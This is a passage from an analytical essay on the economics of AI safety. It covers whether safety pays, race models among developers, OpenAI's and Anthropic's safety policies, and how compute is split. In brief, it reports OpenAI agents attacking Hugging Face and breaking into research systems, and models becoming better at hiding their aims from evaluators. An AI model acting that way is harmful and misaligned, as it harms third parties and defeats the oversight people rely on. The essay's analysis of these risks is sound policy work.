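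### The case that safety pays

Some safety work pays because it improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files or invents figures for a financial report is a bad product.

Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability." Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it overemphasized commercial products, so Anthropic's success with business customers is some evidence that a reputation for caution doesn't ruin sales. It is weaker evidence that caution increases sales, because Anthropic's models are also very good at programming.

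In a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 55 percent of organisations named reliability and invented answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Privacy and security came next, at 53 percent. But the survey doesn't show that these buyers would pay more for a safer model. Better evidence would be customers who paid more for one of two models that differed only in their safeguards.

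The closest cases in Anthropic's recent history are discouraging. Its rule on keeping customers' records probably hurt sales, and security professionals apply for special access to get fewer filters. These customers may care a great deal about safety, but the measures inconvenienced them and mainly protected other people.

A careful company may also find it easier to hire, as in Amodei's story about recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices. In the worked example, the developer needs another $30 million of private benefit to make last-mile work pay. If replacing a good researcher costs $500,000, the work would have to keep 60 researchers from leaving to cover that amount. That is a lot to expect from one measure, though a company's overall reputation might achieve it.

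### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that sells shares has to describe its risks, and Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Several of these risks concern how being careful could hurt the company.

The clearest example of what a developer can lose is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a broader warning that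 the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

These warnings show that a reputation for safety can drive customers away as well as attract them. They don't show how likely any of the listed dangers is, because lawyers include anything that might later lead an investor to complain.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He believes the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors while keeping its grand mission. But the filing may be accurate, and Anthropic may exaggerate its willingness elsewhere. A company has reasons to emphasise sacrifice to recruits and profit to shareholders, so I would give more weight to what it has actually given up.

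### Harms that customers don't notice

Whether safety pays depends mostly on who gets hurt, how soon, and whether anyone can trace the harm to the developer.

| Harm | Who suffers | How the developer would lose money | Reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in a report | The customer | The customer complains or leaves | Strong |
| An agent deletes a company's files | The customer | Immediate complaints, perhaps a lawsuit | Strong |
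| Flattery that worsens a user's mental health | The user, months later | The user may like the product until then | Weak at first |
| Fraud with AI-written messages | Strangers | Victims rarely learn which model the criminal used | Weak |
| A large epidemic or loss of control | Everyone | Possible ruin, but rare and limited to what the company owns | Much weaker than the damage would justify |

Trust and reliability cover the first two rows. A bank will pay for a chatbot that quotes the right interest rate. But it won't necessarily pay to stop strangers from using the same model to make weapons, even if its managers would be horrified by the result.

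The risk of a rare disaster is especially hard for a market to penalize before the disaster happens. Suppose two developers each release five models. One accepts a 5 percent chance of disaster with each release, and the other pays to reduce it to 1 percent. The careless developer still has a 77 percent chance of five releases without a disaster (0.95 to the fifth power), compared with 95 percent for the careful one. A customer who sees only a clean record can hardly tell which developer is careful, so the careful one can't easily charge more for the extra safety.

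Even the developer may find it hard to tell what its safety spending has achieved. Guest and colleagues note that developers get quick feedback on usefulness from users and standard tests, while a reduction in large-scale risk is harder to measure. A manager who spends $150 million on capabilities can show the board a more capable model within months, but if the same money prevents a disaster, there is no visible result to show.

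A delay before the loss weakens the incentive further. If a company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, it values a $100 million loss ten years from now at about $39 million today. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then.

### Motives other than profit

This section has so far assumed that the developer cares only about money. Founders and employees of real companies also don't want to hurt people, and a disaster would harm them along with everyone else. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who believes that has a strong personal reason to pay for safety, regardless of the effect on profits.

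Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to act on such motives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't give a formula for this balance, so directors could approve expensive safeguards without having to show that the spending will be recouped, or could give the public's interests very little weight.

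In the worked example, a developer would do the last-mile work if it gave even a little weight to other people's gains and losses. Releasing the model without the work gives the developer $50 million and costs everyone else $250 million. With the work, the developer gets $20 million and everyone else gains $30 million. A developer that valued a dollar of other people's gains or losses at 11 cents of its own would choose to do the work.

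But even a developer that cared about everyone equally would have to estimate the danger correctly. Suppose it believed that alignment research had already cut the risk to 2 percent, when the true figure was 5 percent. It would then expect society to gain $100 million from an immediate release and $50 million if it did the last-mile work first, so it would skip the work. Anthropic warns investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because the models have become better at hiding their aims.

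## How competition changes the decision

A developer that delays a model mostly loses time if it has no rivals, but with rivals it may also lose customers permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In Tsoy's model, competition among the firms that *use* an AI model increased safety spending because those firms bore the cost of the model's mistakes. But competition among developers can reduce safety spending, at least on work that takes time and mainly protects outsiders.

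### Two developers

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. Each can be careful and do all its last-mile work before release, or be hasty and skip some of it. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with the first developer's profit listed first.

| | Second developer is careful | Second developer is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 40, 40 | −5, 65 |
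| First developer is hasty | 65, −5 | 20, 20 |

If the second developer is careful, the first earns 65 by being hasty and 40 by being careful. If the second is hasty, the first earns 20 by being hasty and loses 5 by being careful. Haste earns 25 more in both cases, so each developer chooses haste whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 20 each when they could have had 40 each if both had been careful.

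A penalty of more than 25 on haste makes care the better choice for each developer, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 30, a developer facing a careful rival gets 35 from haste and 40 from care, and one facing a hasty rival gets −10 from haste and −5 from care. Both developers are then careful, and neither pays the penalty. If a regulator catches only half of the hasty releases, the penalty has to be above 50.

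The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only one of them faces it, that company will be careful and lose 5, while its rival earns 65. A company may therefore sincerely want an industry-wide rule that it wouldn't follow alone.

### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make companies more likely to be careful together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company is more likely to cooperate if

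- it trusts the others to be careful,
- it gains a lot when everyone is careful,
- it loses little by being careful alone,
- it gains little by being hasty alone, and
- it loses a lot when everyone is hasty.

In the invented game, trusting its rival to be careful would not give a developer a reason to be careful itself. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 45p − 5 from care and 45p + 20 from haste, so haste is better by 25 for any p. But suppose customers avoid a hasty developer when they can buy from a careful one, so that being the only hasty developer brings in 30 instead of 65. The expected return from haste is then 10p + 20, and care is better if p is above 71 percent. In that market, a developer that can prove it is being careful gives its rival a reason to be careful too.

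Companies also compete again with each new model. Askell and colleagues point out that this repetition makes cooperation easier, because a company can retaliate. Suppose each developer in the original game stays careful until the other is hasty, and is hasty from then on. A developer that is hasty first gains an extra 25 once but loses 20 in every later round, so cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always above 56 percent. But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing, and companies do much of their last-mile work where rivals can't see it. It also fails if they believe the next model will decide the whole race.

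Drug companies race to market too, and they still test their products. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for the company that causes them. They also note that being first may not be worth much, since a later company can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, AI developers have less reason to hurry than the players in the game.

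### Teams, skill and information

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

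The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 4, the most skilled team has an advantage of 4 over the least skilled, while dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is called enmity. If e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

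If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning from reducing safety against the slightly higher chance of ruining its own victory. With n teams, the two balance at a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. The next table applies the paper's formulas for its three information cases, with e set to 1.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
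|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity always helps. With two teams, no information and μ at 1, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero.

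The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. But the teams choose only once, so they can't use the information to reward a careful rival or respond to a hasty one, which weakens the apparent case for secrecy.

### Cheaper computing power

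A race also depends on what computing power costs. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company with better performance is more likely to win, and a disaster hurts everyone. The main assumptions are

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

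The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a better model safe. If the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer if θ is greater than α ÷ β and less safe otherwise.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose computing power becomes so cheap that a company buys four times as much for each purpose. Its performance doubles. If θ is 1, its odds of avoiding a disaster stay the same. If θ is 2, the odds halve, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to 4.5 to 1, and the company's chance of causing a disaster rises from 10 to 18 percent. If θ is 0.5, that chance falls from 10 to about 7 percent.

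Nobody knows the value of θ, and it probably differs between safety measures. Anthropic's filters now add a much smaller percentage to the cost of running a model than they did in 2025, which suggests a low θ for filtering. Leike expected alignment techniques to stop working on more capable models, which would mean a high θ for alignment.

Giving one company cheaper computing power can make AI development less safe. A small subsidy brings the company closer to the leader or puts it slightly ahead, and its rivals cut corners to keep up. If the subsidy is enormous, the company leads by so much that it can be safe and still stay ahead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, adds that safety can be especially poor when one company has only a slight lead. The present market is close to this, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly overtaking each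 other. A monopoly wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer without rivals may still skip work that mainly protects other people.

### Does a shared danger slow the race?

In 2026, economists published several models of whether developers all slow down when a disaster would ruin every one of them, and the models reach different conclusions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster,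 so it may as well try to win.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this reasoning. Suppose a company expects a rival to release a model with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $1 billion. If the company releases a similar model first, the rival's model no longer matters, but the company's own model carries the same risk. The expected loss is $100 million either way, so only the prize affects the decision, however costly the disaster would be.

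Tan's argument rests on the strong assumptions that the rival is determined to go ahead and that the winner takes nearly everything. The risk also no longer cancels out if the company's release would add to the danger from the rival's release instead of replacing it. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which companies choose before the race begins and cooperation can last if the loss from a disaster would exceed the gain from being first.

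*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

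Suppose both firms start level with safety, and their profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced and by 10 percent if they kept pace with safety. Both do better by keeping pace if racing carries more than about a 10 percent annual risk of disaster. Below that, the extra growth outweighs the danger for the firms, even if the public would disagree.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide, since real companies respond to each other, often within weeks.

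*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the danger when three companies race from the first AI that can automate the engineering of AI models to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race would take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If only one company followed the rule, the others would slow down only partly, and most of the danger would remain.

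In Gan's model, competition for the prize explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk. The rest arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others. These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent starting risk come from a forecasting group's scenario, and Gan sets the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that they race at the assumed speed. The large role of competition is therefore partly an assumption. When Gan lowers the starting risk to 25 percent, competition explains 44 percent of the difference.

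The models differ mainly in how rivals respond to restraint. A company that holds back loses a great deal and protects few people if its rival goes ahead regardless, but both companies may gain if the rival slows down too.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online game simulating an AI race. Each player ran a company competing against one rival and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company one step forward, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two tied.

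A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The more often a winner had played unsafe, the higher the risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results did not support either of the researchers' advance predictions, which were that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

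They then looked for other patterns. In a tied race, participants who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. People who were ahead tended to play more safely if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect disappeared among people who had just played unsafe themselves. The evidence that people copy an unsafe rival is therefore stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

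The rules also strongly rewarded a little haste, so it isn't surprising that so many people played unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe every round gets 59 points. A single unsafe choice wins the race. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points.

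The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm to outsiders. Most participants had presumably never run a company, either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did.

### OpenAI's testing and its rivals

The theory predicts that competition will shorten tests and make companies' caution depend on their rivals. Some of OpenAI's conduct fits.

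In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published at about the same time, says the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up and added deeper studies by experts.

This explanation is reasonable, but competition could still be part of the cause, since it is one reason developers release models so often. Automated tests may also find as much in a day as people once found in a month, but they are less likely to replace an expert who needs time to think of a new kind of attack. In 2026, SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and found a serious fault in the first four, but a fault that took two months to find would have reached the public.

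The same update contains a clause about rivals. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI sets itself four conditions. It would

1. confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed,
2. admit publicly that it was making an adjustment,
3. assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
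4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A sensible argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help prevents less harm and still annoys honest customers. But each company could use this argument in turn. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above a careless rival's, a third company could lower its own to just above OpenAI's, and so on. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but each small reduction could look harmless on its own.

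Critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a broader complaint in their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The policy does leave a lot to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject recommendations from the company's own safety advisers. OpenAI has apparently never announced an adjustment under the clause.

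In the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed its own AI development over security concerns, which the simple theory doesn't predict. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

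The 2025 policy required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused many of its Astra projects, let others continue under stricter controls, and released the model in September. Whether this satisfied the policy depends on whether the new controls were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the policy.

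This disaster slowed the race for a while, though Tan predicts that small ones won't. Perhaps the danger felt more real once OpenAI's own agents had broken into its research systems. The company also had reason to fear lawsuits, new laws and another attack, and OpenAI itself would have had to pay for any of these. The pause lasted only two weeks, but it was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI made it without any guarantee that its rivals would wait.

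### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to stop training regardless of what other developers did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

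Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe.

This is the −5 in the invented game. A company that is careful alone does badly, and the public may gain little if its rival is hasty anyway. This argument is weaker if rivals respond to the company's caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. By that reasoning, the commitment Anthropic gave up was useful. But it had to be credible to slow rivals down, and a promise that a company can delete in a new version of its policy isn't very credible.

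The change also shows how unreliable a voluntary promise is once it becomes expensive to keep. Anthropic made this one when stopping was a distant possibility and withdrew it when its models were much closer to the danger it had in mind. But two months later the company still took the precaution of keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, although no rival had agreed to do the same.

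### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it because they want the same employees, customers or good press. His evidence is that other companies became more interested in Anthropic's practices after recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic.

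In the invented game, this would mean that a hasty company loses good staff. If haste brings in an extra 25 and the lost staff are worth 30, both companies will be careful without any law. But recruits can't easily see whether a company spent three more weeks checking a model.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. Leading the race gives a company more influence, but it also speeds up the whole field. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He doesn't say how many recruits there were or how many practices others copied.

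Some better evidence comes from OpenAI. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. Another footnote credits Meta with helping to inspire the criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI also took in embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would do similar work at OpenAI.

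Pressure from governments could explain much of the same pattern. If companies all expect the same law, their policies will look alike even without copying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists largely to show how the company meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Embedded evaluators also had government support before OpenAI's programme began. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, advocated similar steps.

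The footnotes are the strongest evidence for copying, because OpenAI names its sources. It wrote the footnotes in April 2025, before California passed its law and the EU finished its code, although drafts of the code were already public. The evaluators are weaker evidence, because Anthropic's example and the accord came within weeks of each other. Both explanations are probably partly right. One company may develop a practice that regulators then consider requiring, which gives other companies another reason to adopt it.

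Companies have mostly copied things that cost little compared with training a model, such as reports, criteria and access for a few outsiders. There is much less evidence that they copy long delays or expensive safeguards. A less welcome similarity is that OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision both make the company's caution depend partly on its rivals.

Both companies now say that they can't solve this alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures that change their incentives. One would expect this from companies in a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that expects no such measures also loses nothing by asking for them.

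### Cheaper open models from China

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with companies that publish their models' weights, and the best of these models are Chinese. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the leading developers have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run and which some people consider safer. A customer that runs such a model on its own computers avoids the supplier's filters and record-keeping rules. A company like Anthropic therefore loses more business from any safeguard that annoys customers.

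Lower prices leave less money for safeguards too. Suppose a developer charges $10 for usage that costs it $6 in computing power. Anthropic's 2025 filter, which added 23.7 percent to the computing cost, would reduce the profit from $4 to $2.58. If cheap open models force the price down to $7, the profit without a filter is only $1, and the same filter would turn it into a loss of 42 cents. The 2026 filter, which adds about 1 percent, would cost about 6 cents and remain affordable. Price competition therefore makes expensive safeguards harder to keep and research on cheaper ones more valuable.

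The United States may also be unable to penalize a Chinese developer. If only the American company in the invented game faces a penalty of 30, it will be careful and lose 5 while its foreign rival earns 65. The American company would then have good reason to fight the penalty, and politicians who worry about losing to China would have a reason to listen.

Open models also weaken the case for caution, because withholding a model like Claude Mythos 5 prevents less harm once anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the release of such an open model meets the first requirement of its clause, since users can remove the model's safeguards.

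Openness might in theory slow the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its research findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies share far less than this. Moonshot publishes a finished model but not everything it learned while making it, and the leading American companies publish neither their weights nor most of their research.

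Chinese developers also give safety some weight. Moonshot has promised not to extend the frontier of hacking ability. If it keeps that promise, its open models won't be better at hacking than the leading closed models, so American companies that release dangerous abilities more slowly would slow Moonshot down as well. Other Chinese developers may not have made such a promise.

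## How a company divides computing power, time and staff

Even a developer that wants to be careful must divide limited computing power among safety work, training stronger models and serving customers. Anthropic tells investors that its computing power is "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes this from the company's S-1 filing and builds an economic model of how to divide such a pool.

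Suppose a company could earn $5 by selling an hour on one of its chips. If customers are waiting, using that hour for safety research costs the company $5 in lost sales, so a project that used 10,000 chips for a week would cost $8.4 million. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, the research costs almost nothing extra. Anthropic usually has customers waiting, since it reports that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply.

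Computing power used for safety may cost a company more than the revenue it could have earned from customers. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and seems to reserve for research some chips that customers would pay to use. Gan infers that the company values an hour of research above the revenue the same hour would earn. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 similarly. He thinks Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up the development of its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Safety teams that ask for more chips compete with this plan.

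### Fixed bills and the cost of delay

Anthropic buys most of its computing power under multi-year contracts signed well before it uses the chips. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, presumably a narrower category. If the $800 billion came due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $20 billion a quarter, more than the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026. The real schedule may be quite different, but the company has to keep growing to pay these bills, and it relies on new models for much of that growth.

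A company that rents chips by the day can return them while it waits for more tests. A company with fixed contracts has to keep paying, but it can use the chips for something else. If a new model would earn $7 per chip-hour and an older one earns $5, serving customers with the older model during a delay reduces the loss to $2 per chip-hour, plus the business of any customers who leave for a rival. This works only if the chips suit the new task. Anthropic warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

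Some contracts are also easier to leave than they look. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing highlighted by Willison (2026). If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period. Because SpaceX can leave too, Anthropic can't count on having these chips in 2029.

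A stock market listing may also make it harder to delay a model's release. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that investors will demand steady growth and profits. If a delay makes a listed company miss its forecast, its share price may fall, and it would then have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling 5 percent of its shares, but at $800 billion it would have to sell 6.25 percent. Employees who own shares, including those who decide whether a model is ready, would also lose money.

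### Who can decide to wait

New shareholders will have little power to punish Anthropic's leaders for a delay. The company has five classes of common stock and is offering only one of them to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The S-1 divides control as follows:

- A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board.
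- The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Employees get a special class of shares that can vote on a few matters only.
- Members of the public get one vote per share, but the founders can outvote them.

Anthropic's trust is meant to help the company balance profit against its public purpose, so it could protect safety spending, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. In practice, he expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. The arrangement protects the leadership from impatient investors whether or not that leadership is careful.

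Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation has a similar limitation, because it allows spending on safety but doesn't require a minimum. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue if they think the directors have ignored their duty to balance profit with other people's interests, but it doesn't let those other people sue. OpenAI has the same legal form, so this alone can't explain any difference between the two companies.

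This freedom may also lower Anthropic's stock price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the stock lower because of the public benefit duty, especially if another dispute like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it can afford a lower price for now. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company will go ahead with embedded evaluators by itself, but it will slow its frontier research only if the whole industry does.

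### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve chips for safety. Over four years, it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was for core alignment research, so it would not have covered filters, monitoring or most other work on finished models.

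The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI still does alignment research in other teams, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found no named successor to the dissolved team.

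Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the computing power it promised would have been a shrinking share of the company's total. The pledge covered 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. After two years at that rate, capacity would be nine times as large, and 20 percent of the original amount would be only about 2 percent of the total. The pledge also had no published schedule or outside auditor. OpenAI could have delayed using most of the promised computing power until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, without breaking the letter of its promise.

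### How much goes to safety now

Arb Research estimated that in 2025 safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at Anthropic, less than 3 percent at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2 percent at Meta and less than 1 percent at xAI. These are rough upper limits based on public information, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

The review also defines safety narrowly, as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended effects. It leaves out most work on misuse, policy and the security of data centres, so it may not count people who build filters against weapons requests or search logs for criminals, although they do much of the last-mile work. The same review estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on "iterative alignment", which includes ordinary training to make a model follow instructions. Adding them to the count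 would make the industry look far more focused on safety.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power in the week of July 13–20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research that AI systems carried out themselves used about 12 percent. The safety figure is based on best-effort labels from that one week, and the company doesn't normally plan its computing power by individual workload.

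Gan calculates from the S-1 that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. If the other 73 percent had all gone to research, safety research's six percent of that would have been about 4.4 percent of the total. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, and 4.4 percent of that is roughly $240 million. The true amount is probably lower, because the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use.

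It is good that Anthropic published the figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing power, how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also wants its outside evaluators to check these numbers. If other companies published theirs, a sudden fall in safety research would be much easier to notice.

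### Why a safety total can mislead

Two companies can publish the same total for safety work but divide it differently. For example, each may report that 6 percent of its research computing power goes to safety. The first uses five of the six points to reduce invented facts and one to reduce catastrophic risk, while the second does the reverse. The first company's work mostly improves a product that customers already pay for, so it would probably happen anyway. The second company devotes five times as large a share to dangers that mainly affect outsiders.

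Safety spending can also fall because safeguards have become more efficient. Anthropic's research made its filters much cheaper to run, so a safety total that included them would fall sharply, although the newer filters seem to work at least as well. Such totals also barely reflect some of the most expensive precautions. A company that delays a model for a month may lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales without using any extra chips for safety.

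A more useful account would list separately what the company spends on improving reliability, preventing misuse and preventing loss of control, so that readers could see which dangers the money was meant to address. It would also separate research from safeguards in daily use. Companies would still have to use judgement in classifying some spending, because a better method for overseeing AI agents can make the agents both safer and more productive.

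### Taking chips from customers or from research

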